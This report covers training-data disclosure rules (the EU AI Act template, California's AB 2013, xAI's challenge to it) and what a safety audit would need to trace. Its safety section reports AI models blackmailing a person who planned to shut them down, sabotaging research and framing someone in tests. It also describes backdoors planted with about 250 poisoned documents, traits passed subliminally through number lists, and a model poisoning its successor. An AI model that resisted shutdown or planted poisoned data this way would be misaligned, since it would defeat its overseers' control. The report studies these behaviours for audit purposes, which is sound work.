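Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. The duty covers every stage of training and applies to open-weight models too. Developers must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which demands more detail about some sources than others:

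| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link if there is one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
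| Web pages it crawled itself | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users | Whether it trained on their data, and which services collected it |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it |
| Anything else | A description in words |

Developers also give the date they last collected data and say which of three broad ranges the total amount of each type falls into. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Developers must describe how they respected opt-outs from text and data mining and how they removed illegal content.

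The thresholds matter to authors because they affect which datasets a developer must name. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. If a developer trained on public text datasets totalling 5 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens. Books3 has 196,640 books, or about 26 billion tokens at 130,000 tokens per book, so the developer could train on all of it without naming it.

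The list of domain names has a similar gap. A developer that took text from two million domains would list the top 200,000, while a small company would list the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower. A national newspaper would probably be on the larger developer's list, but a novelist's own website probably would not. If the developer took a pirated copy of her novel from a file-sharing site, the list could include the site's domain but not the novel's title.

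To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of their data. It asks for little information about licensed data because rights holders already know about the licences they signed. It recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can check whether a developer has completed the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2, 2025.

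### What three readers can learn about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on September 2, a day before the model's release in the EU. OpenAI chose the highest range for every type of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The summary names only one dataset, Common Crawl, the archive of web pages that also features in the news publishers' lawsuit.

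A novelist could search Common Crawl's public index for her own website. A match would show that the archive had copied the site, but not that OpenAI had trained on it. Her best other lead is OpenAI's statement that its most relevant crawled sources include "document-hosting and sharing services", which it does not name. People sometimes upload pirated books to such services. OpenAI says it uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when deciding which sites to exclude, which is somewhat reassuring, but mostly about the best-known pirate sites.

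OpenAI discloses the name of its crawler, GPTBot, so a news publisher can look for it in its server logs. OpenAI also discloses that the crawled data dates from approximately March 2013 to May 2026, though the company was founded in late 2015 and announced GPTBot in 2023. It doesn't explain the earlier dates, but someone else may have collected the oldest pages, or the dates may refer to when the pages appeared. OpenAI says GPTBot respects websites' instructions not to crawl them, but publishers couldn't have blocked GPTBot by name for most of that period. OpenAI says it also applies such instructions to public web datasets where they are available.

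A publisher cannot tell from OpenAI's summary whether its own domain was a major source. The template calls for a list of domain names, but OpenAI gives categories such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". News sites are not among them, though OpenAI does not present the categories as complete. Google's summary for Gemma 4 also gives categories: educational, government, legal and research websites.

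The template tells developers to list the top 10% of domain names and suggests a downloadable file, so categories are hard to accept as a complete answer, though developers might cite the Commission's notice, which asks for the domains "in a summarised narrative form". Even a full list would leave out the pages ChatGPT fetches to answer a question, because the mandatory sections cover only data a model learns from.

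OpenAI is also vague about licences. The template has "yes" and "no" boxes for whether the developer has licensed data from rights holders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and wrote that its partnerships "may include" rights to display content or access to archives. A publisher negotiating a licence would want to know whether competitors had sold training rights, but could not find out from this answer.

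The summary is somewhat more useful to a safety researcher. OpenAI collected the most recent data no later than August 6, 2026, so the training data described in the summary could not have included questions written after that date. This helps a researcher choose a fair test for a dangerous skill. However, OpenAI says the same disclosures cover later releases of the model, so the researcher would need to check that the date still applies to the version being tested.

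OpenAI also names three of its models, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, as sources of synthetic data. A researcher who finds a strange tendency in GPT-6 Astra could test these earlier models for it. Their own summaries might help too, but *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists a summary for the Luna version of GPT-5.6 and none for Sol or Terra. OpenAI doesn't specify which version of GPT-5.6 it used, and it doesn't name the specialised internal and third-party models it also used.

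The researcher would still not know how much of the data was synthetic, which tasks the model learned from it, or whether OpenAI had removed material about weapons. The template has no field specifically for dangerous knowledge. Its section on removing illegal content expressly excludes the selection of data to make a model more capable, though that selection would be of great interest to a safety auditor.

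### How other developers have filled in the template

Most large developers were slow to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* notes that OpenAI released GPT-5 with only a very brief description of its training data, five days after the duty took effect. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller organisations, plus a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model.

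Blankvoort and colleagues devised a scoring system with 242 questions. Each answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1 and is weighted by importance, and the averages give grades for transparency and usefulness. Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft responded to a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

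By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that it thought should have one but did not. It had given GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and had given no summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta above a C for usefulness. The lab also cited a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office was investigating compliance.

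These grades measure how well a developer completed the template, so a developer can earn a high grade without telling outsiders much. The image company Bria earned an A for usefulness with little disclosure because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The graders also work from published documents, so they cannot confirm that a developer's answers are true.

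### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the training datasets, and it reaches back to systems released since January 1, 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the 12 topics that a developer must cover:

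- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, in ranges if necessary
- the types of data
- whether the data includes copyrighted or otherwise protected material, or is all in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
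- how and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when collection took place and whether it continues
- when the developer first used the data
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft, or for national defence. It sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI, a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state Justice Department has asked for money to do so.

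OpenAI's Californian statement covers the data for all its systems together. It lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. A novelist cannot learn from it which sites the public material came from, a news publisher cannot learn who the partners are, and a safety researcher cannot connect the human trainers or synthetic data to a particular model. Comparing the statement with the EU summary also raises a question about dates, because the crawled data for GPT-6 Astra supposedly goes back to 2013.

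#### xAI's challenge

In December 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block California's training data law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

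Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026 to suspend enforcement of the law against xAI while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily than other speech, and faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard arguments on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

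*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that xAI's trade secret claim depends on how much detail the law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic published general statements without apparent harm, and xAI has published one too. If such statements are enough to comply, the law poses little risk to xAI but also does little to help authors. xAI's claim would be stronger if California required enough detail to be useful to an author.

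The appeal could also affect laws that matter more for safety. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's free speech arguments would threaten California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of advanced models to disclose safety information. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports similar concerns among legal experts.

### Proposals to disclose individual works

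Several proposals would help owners find out about particular works:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act (US, 2024) | Make developers file a notice with the US Copyright Office summarising the copyrighted works they used | Lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| TRAIN Act (US, 2025) | Let an owner who believes in good faith that a developer used their work obtain a subpoena for training records | Introduced in the Senate as S.2455; it lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |
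| AB 412 (California, 2025) | Let owners ask a developer whether it trained on their works | Passed the Assembly in 2025 and was still in the state Senate at the end of that year |
| European Parliament resolution (March 2026) | Call for an itemised list of the copyrighted works used in training | Adopted, but not binding |

*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) reviews 40 laws, court rulings and policy documents from 2019 to June 2026, mainly from the EU and the US. None gave developers a general duty to acknowledge to authors that their works were used in training.

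#### The case for listing works

Rights holders argue that they cannot enforce their rights against a use they cannot see. Kochetkov makes the same point about academic authors, who lack the evidence that developers and data intermediaries hold. *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a background paper by committee staff for a California Legislature hearing, states that many creators do not know which works developers used for training.

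The staff also listed tools that already let owners search for their work. *The Atlantic* has one for Books3, and Have I Been Trained covers the image dataset behind Stable Diffusion. Both exist because outsiders could examine those datasets, so they don't help with private ones. The strongest reason for a legal duty to disclose is that, without one, owners can most easily discover use by the developers that were most open about their data.

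#### Trade secrets, cost and legal risk

Developers argue that their choice of data is part of what makes their models good. xAI told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is a serious objection to publishing a complete list of works, and a stronger one to publishing the proportions of the data mix. It is a much weaker objection to telling a novelist whether her novel was in the data, because a rival would learn almost nothing from the answer.

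Identifying who owns the training text would also be expensive. Web text rarely comes with a reliable record of ownership, and the experts for different publishers suing OpenAI used different thresholds for a match. A developer could answer individual requests more cheaply if the owner supplied the text, but it would still need to search enormous datasets. Books are easier to identify if the developer has a catalogue like the one in Bartz.

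Disclosure can also help the people suing a developer. Under the assumptions used above for Books3, five million pirated books would come to about 650 billion tokens. That is well over the 3% threshold, so a developer that trained on them would probably have to name the library they came from. US companies have no constitutional right to withhold records on the grounds that they might be incriminating, but they have an obvious reason to describe such data vaguely or avoid using it.

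In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no summary named any data source involved in lawsuits over AI training. That seems too sweeping for summaries that name Common Crawl, as OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra later did, but admitting to using a huge web archive is much less damaging than admitting to using a pirate library. The summaries alone don't show whether disputed sources are missing because developers have stopped using them, because the sources fall below the disclosure thresholds, or because the summaries are incomplete.

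A right to ask about one's own works, as in AB 412, looks like the best of these proposals for authors. It would reveal less than a public list and cost less than a lawsuit. A developer would need to check that the person asking owned the work, or a competitor could work out what is in the dataset by sending thousands of requests. Safety researchers instead need to know what kinds of data were used and in what proportions. A developer could give that information to an auditor in confidence, although plaintiffs might still obtain it in discovery.

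### Copyright and other aims in the legislative record

Copyright had a strong influence on the EU rule. According to Recital 107 of the AI Act, the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. One section of the template is entirely about opt-outs from text and data mining. France's culture minister set up a task force to draft a template for the summary that France could promote at the European level (CSPLA, 2024).

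But the Commission also lists aims unrelated to copyright. It wants the summaries to help people exercise their data protection rights, companies judge how diverse a model's data is, and researchers study a model's risks and limitations. It also hopes to make markets more competitive, partly by having developers disclose which other models' outputs they trained on. That last aim led to one of the template's most useful fields for safety researchers.

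The Commission received more than 430 responses to its consultation and later took comments from 111 participants, including AI companies, rights holders and academics. Some requirements seem to have become lighter between an earlier draft and the final version. According to Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*, the draft required developers to list the top 10% of domain names for each type of data and give the collection period for the main public datasets. The final template allows a single list that represents all the types, and requires collection dates only if the developer can't link to the dataset. These changes favour developers, but lobbying may not have caused them, since the Commission also wanted a simple form.

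Copyright had less influence on AB 2013. Only two of the law's 12 disclosure topics directly concern protected material or licences, and the committee that analysed the bill deals with privacy and consumer protection. In court, California defends the law as a source of consumer information that helps people compare systems and see where biases or limitations might come from. AI researchers supporting the law in court argue that undisclosed training data can hide benchmark contamination as well as copyrighted material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free speech organisation, likewise defends the law as a way to inform the public about AI systems.

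## Subliminal learning and data poisoning: what a safety audit must trace

Copyright plaintiffs search training data for particular works, and the European disclosure rules require developers to describe it by source. Neither approach would find the data behind some of a model's bad behaviour. That data may look harmless and belong to nobody, or it may be a few hundred documents among many millions. Two experiments from 2025 illustrate the problem for a safety audit.

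### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave one language model, the teacher, a trait such as an obsession with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those lists. The student sometimes picked up the trait, though the lists never mentioned it. A misaligned teacher, one that tends to act against its developers' intentions, could pass on its misalignment in the same way.

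Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models. They told the teacher to love a particular animal, asked it for three-digit numbers, and automatically discarded any reply that contained anything else. They trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about the animal. They then gave it 50 prompts, 100 times each, and counted the answers that named the animal. For a Qwen model that kept its default instructions, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

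One proposed explanation is that a model's tokens are entangled, so making one more likely also makes some unrelated ones more likely. A teacher that is more likely to say "wolf" would then produce slightly different numbers, and a student trained to match those numbers would also become more likely to say "wolf". This fits another result from Cloud and colleagues, who saw no transmission when the teacher and student came from different base models.

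The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adjusts them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, and the rank r sets how many numbers the developer trains. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning changes 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000. With the default instructions, the student named wolves 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1.

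That is reassuring about developers who train all of a model's weights, but less so about the many companies that customise models with LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies.

An auditor could easily miss the trait by testing the student without the system prompt used in training. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time was trained and tested under the same system prompt, a standing instruction that introduced it as Qwen. When tested without that prompt, the same student named wolves only 12.9% of the time. The share also depended on the prompt's wording, reaching 97.9% when the prompt introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing.

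Searching the training data would not help either. A search for "wolf" would return nothing, and no rights holder will search for random numbers. The most useful evidence would be a record of which model generated the numbers, because an auditor could then test that model for the trait. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, removed the effect by having the student ignore the tokens that it and the teacher would have predicted differently. An auditor could look for those tokens, but only if the developer had kept both models.

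### A backdoor from 250 documents

Data poisoning means deliberately adding harmful examples to a model's training data. One aim is to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger.

Earlier studies of poisoning in pretraining, the long first stage of training, assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data. This made large models look safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, on datasets that grew with the model from 6 billion to 260 billion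 tokens.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size tested. At 1,000 tokens each, they would make up about 0.004% of the smallest dataset and 0.0001% of the largest. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest dataset would have to plant 260,000 documents of that length. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

The largest of these models is small by current standards. The main backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a more elaborate behaviour might take more documents. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training could weaken the backdoor. Even so, the result shows that a developer cannot rely on a large dataset for protection.

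An auditor who knows the trigger can find the poisoned documents quickly with a text search, but nobody tells the auditor what the trigger is. Checking ownership does not help, because an attacker who writes the documents owns the copyright and can license them. A developer could therefore have a licence for every document in a poisoned dataset. The EU summary would not reveal the problem either, since developers need not name small datasets.

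Influence scores have two weaknesses for tracing a backdoor. First, they explain a particular output, and a model with a backdoor produces nothing suspicious until someone triggers it. Second, even after the backdoor is triggered, removing any one of the 250 poisoned documents changes almost nothing if 200 would have been enough to create it. The auditor therefore has to remove documents in groups, and a provenance record can suggest which groups to try, such as all the files from one website in one week.

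### When the cause is missing data

Training data can also improve a model's behaviour in situations the data never describes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario. The model is given a company's emails, which show that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can threaten to expose him.

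The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and averaged its misbehaviour over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that reason about ethics | 29 million | About 3% |
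| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice chats matched the best result with 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Similar gains persisted through reinforcement learning, a later training stage that makes a model's high-scoring attempts at tasks more likely.

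A search for training text about blackmail would have missed the data that reduced blackmail, and probably the main cause too. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the safety training had a gap, because it was almost all ordinary chats and rarely had the model act on its own with software tools. In the test, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. Influence functions can score only existing examples, so they cannot detect such a gap. To find it, an auditor needs a description of the situations the training covered.

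That description also helps an auditor interpret a good test score. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, so an auditor who saw only the score would trust it too much.

The record must cover every stage of training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could go through identical alignment fine-tuning and end up with different values, depending on the documents they had trained on just beforehand. An audit of the fine-tuning data alone would find no difference between the two models.

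Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents work better than chats for this purpose. Their experiments are strong evidence of how each dataset affected these models, but an auditor could not use them to predict the effect of a new dataset.

### What tracing tools have done for safety

Anthropic researchers were the first to compute influence scores for a language model with 52 billion weights. Their paper, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023), looked for the training texts behind a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. The highest-scoring texts for a small model mostly shared phrases with the statement, while those for the largest model shared its themes and included science fiction about machines that want to survive. This was early evidence that a model can pick up a tendency from texts that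 don't share the wording of its output. But nobody retrained the large model without those texts, so their influence remained an estimate.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, looks for matching text instead of estimating influence, which makes it faster. It searches trillions of tokens of training data for long word-for-word matches with a reply from one of the institute's OLMo models, and displays the matching documents within seconds. The institute can offer this because it publishes everything it trains on. An auditor can use the tool to check whether a false claim or a dangerous instruction appears in the data. But a match doesn't prove that the document caused the reply, and OLMoTrace could not trace a model's fondness for wolves to a list of numbers, because the list would contain no matching words.

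#### Removing the suspects and retraining

More recent studies check their scores by retraining. Several are about emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it misbehave much more widely.

*Concept Influence* (2026) scores training examples by their influence on a concept inside the model, such as "evil", and not only on one particular output. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on a mixture of good and bad examples, then retrained it without the highest-scoring ones. This made the model substantially less "evil" with every dataset they tested. Training on only the worst 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more "evil" than training on the full mixture. The method beat ordinary influence functions throughout. Another method, which skips the influence calculation and needs less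 compute, also did well when the bad training data resembled the test questions.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that influence scores could be used to raise or lower misalignment, depending on which examples the researchers kept. They also graded each piece of advice on qualities such as how wrong and how assertive it was. These grades partly correlated with influence, but filtering by them worked less well than filtering by the scores. This is good evidence that an auditor should not just read the data and remove whatever looks worst. However, the most influential examples differed between models, so a list made for one model may not work for another. The researchers also couldn't explain why those examples mattered, which would make it hard to write better data.

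*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a test that resembles a mild poisoning attack. The test plants false facts in the training data, for instance by changing "Italy" to "Canada". It then removes the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, retrains the model and counts how often the model still repeats the errors. Attribution methods did better than simpler baselines. But a planted fact about a country probably shares names with the questions about it, which makes it far easier to trace than a trait hidden in numbers.

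An attribution method can also show an auditor which of a model's internal features a training example changed, as well as how much the example mattered. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used a sparse autoencoder to split a model's internal activity into more interpretable features. They then fitted a simple equation that predicts a behaviour from those features, and estimated how each fine-tuning example changed the equation. Retraining without the examples they flagged improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

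These studies mostly remove data from fine-tuning datasets, which are small enough to train on repeatedly. In the first and third studies, the researchers also knew the data contained bad examples. A harder test would hide a poisoned set or a subliminal trait in a large mixture and give the auditor only the finished model and its data.

#### Data that the model writes itself

Reinforcement learning makes it unclear what the counterfactual, a model trained without a given example, should be. The model produces a rollout (a complete attempt at a task), and a grader scores it. Training on that rollout changes the model, so all its later rollouts change too. If an auditor deletes one rollout from early in the run, the remaining data no longer matches what the model would have produced without it. An influence estimate that treats the dataset as fixed misses this effect. *Which Rollout Taught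 It That?* (2026) discusses the limits of attribution in this setting.

A more practical approach is to remove a whole task and repeat the run. Kutasov and colleagues do this when they suspect one training environment has caused a problem. To do the same, an auditor needs the tasks, the graders, the scores and regular checkpoints. Copyright gives developers little reason to keep these, because hardly anyone is likely to sue over an attempt a model wrote itself.

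### What a court needs and what an auditor needs

| | Copyright case | Safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer copy this work, or does the model or its output contain it? | Which data or training decision caused this behaviour, and would changing it help? |
| Unit | A work | A behaviour, which may depend on thousands of examples or on a gap |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Enough suspicion to justify an experiment, then the result of the experiment |
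| Cost of a miss | An owner loses a claim or a payment | A harmful tendency reaches users or passes into later models |
| Stages covered | Mainly those where outside works enter, from acquisition to fine-tuning | All of them, including synthetic data and reinforcement learning |
| Who may see the result | The parties, their experts and the judge, with redacted filings for the public | The developer and approved evaluators, with redacted reports for the public |

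The difference in standards of proof follows from the costs. Suppose an experiment that would reliably detect a backdoor costs $100,000, and missing the backdoor would cost $50 million. The experiment is worth running if:

probability of a backdoor > $100,000 / $50 million = 0.2%

In the membership inference example above, a flagged book had only an 11% chance of having been in the training data if the developer used 1% of the candidates. Those odds would be useless as proof in court, but an auditor who got them for a suspicious dataset should investigate it. The auditor can tolerate many false alarms as long as follow-up tests take little effort, while a developer that has to pay damages for each false match can't.

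Copyright plaintiffs and safety auditors both need provenance records. A novelist can use an entry to learn which pirate site supplied her book, and an auditor can use the same entry to find which files to remove if that site turns out to be poisoned. But the auditor also needs fields that a copyright case rarely requires, such as the model that generated synthetic data and the system prompt it was given.

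Both also need a searchable corpus. An auditor could look for a suspected trigger by searching for short runs of words, just as the news publishers did to find their articles. The auditor would also want to search the rollouts, which contain no newspaper articles for publishers to sue over unless the model reproduced one.

The third thing both royalty services and safety teams need is validated influence estimates. Both can check an estimate by retraining the model without the highest-scoring examples. However, a method that passes this check for songs may not find the source of a model's deception. If royalties pay for most of the research, the tests will probably measure how well a method divides credit among known works, and the harder cases in this section will get less attention.

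### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Safety evaluators have recently gained some of the access that litigants get through discovery. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

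Training data appears to be within METR's scope. Anthropic described training information as too commercially sensitive to publish and presented deep access for evaluators as the alternative. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic's examples of what it will withhold are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. It can share the architecture details if someone inside the company approves. But access to internal systems does not necessarily include a tool that searches everything Claude trained on, and Anthropic does not appear to have promised one.

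On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower arrangements with four organisations. Training data is expressly included for some of them, as the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show:

| Evaluator | Access related to training | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Relevant training data, selected checkpoints and records of changes to training | Four months |
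| METR | Rollouts and checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo is the best placed of the four to trace a model's tendency to its source. One of the questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether training gave models an incentive to subvert human control. METR has access to the stage where attribution is least developed. But neither OpenAI nor the evaluators have announced a search of all the pretraining data, where a few hundred poisoned documents would be hardest to find.

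OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

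#### How this compares with discovery

The greatest advantage of discovery is that a court can force a company to produce evidence. A judge could order OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, but an evaluator who wants more has to ask the company. If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. This puts some pressure on OpenAI, but no court enforces the requests.

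Embedded evaluators have better access to current models than the publishers do. The publishers' claims about o3 and GPT-5 are on hold, while METR and Apollo can examine models that OpenAI has not released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. It also warns that a misaligned model might try to poison its successor. Subliminal learning suggests one way this could happen even if nothing in the data looks suspicious, at least between closely related models.

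Evaluators can also trace a problem to any source their access lets them examine. A litigant's requests must relate to its claims, so a publisher looking for its articles has no reason to ask which synthetic data made a model deceptive.

Neither route gives the public much of the evidence. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a lawsuit, a judge can decide whether a document stays sealed, whereas for METR's report Anthropic decides whether information falls into a category that it may redact. METR can tell readers when a redaction affected its findings.

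An earlier review shows why it matters who sees the full record. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. According to 春夏冬, the unpublished version of Anthropic's report contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded. After reading these examples, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested.

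Litigation may even reduce what these evaluators can see. Anthropic withholds legally privileged information from METR, so a memorisation study that a company runs through its lawyers could be unavailable to safety auditors as well as to plaintiffs.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Any such standard should let evaluators search the full training corpus and see the provenance records and reinforcement learning logs. The news publishers have been able to search OpenAI's training data since 2024, though the sandbox made this difficult, and they were only looking for their own articles.

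## The Pile: how legal risk changes what researchers can study

Researchers without a court order or an agreement with a developer can study only training data that someone has published. For several years, many of them used the Pile, a collection of English text that included Books3, a set of pirated books. The Pile is no longer available from its original site, and most large developers now disclose little about what they train on. Copyright lawsuits contributed to these changes, but it is hard to tell how much.

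### From the Pile to the Common Pile

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pile on December 31, 2020. It contained 886 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including web pages, scientific papers, code, court opinions and film subtitles. Books3, which came from a piracy site called Bibliotik, accounted for 108 gigabytes, or 12%.

In early 2021 EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, a model it had trained on the Pile. According to EleutherAI's announcement *The Common Pile v0.1*, GPT-Neo was the first large language model whose creators had also published its training data. The Pile then became a standard resource for other developers, as Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* notes. Wei and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models also trained on the Pile.

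In July 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group, Rights Alliance, got Books3 taken offline with notices under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets copyright owners ask a website to remove infringing material. By 2024 the whole Pile had been removed from its original site under what Open Future calls "pressure from rightsholders", though copies remained on file-sharing services. The Pile also included subtitles from tens of thousands of YouTube videos, and YouTube argued that collecting them broke its terms of service.

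EleutherAI and its partners released a successor, the Common Pile, in June 2025. It has eight terabytes of text, about nine times as much as the Pile, all openly licensed or in the public domain. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) explains that earlier collections of openly licensed text were too small or too low in quality to train a good model.

The project took two years, partly because it is hard to find out what licence a text has. Automatic tools worked well enough only for code. For everything else, the team relied on information from trusted sources and checked by hand for "laundered" licences, where someone has posted another person's work under an open licence without the right to do so. Public domain status was even harder to establish, because it varies between countries and often nobody can prove it.

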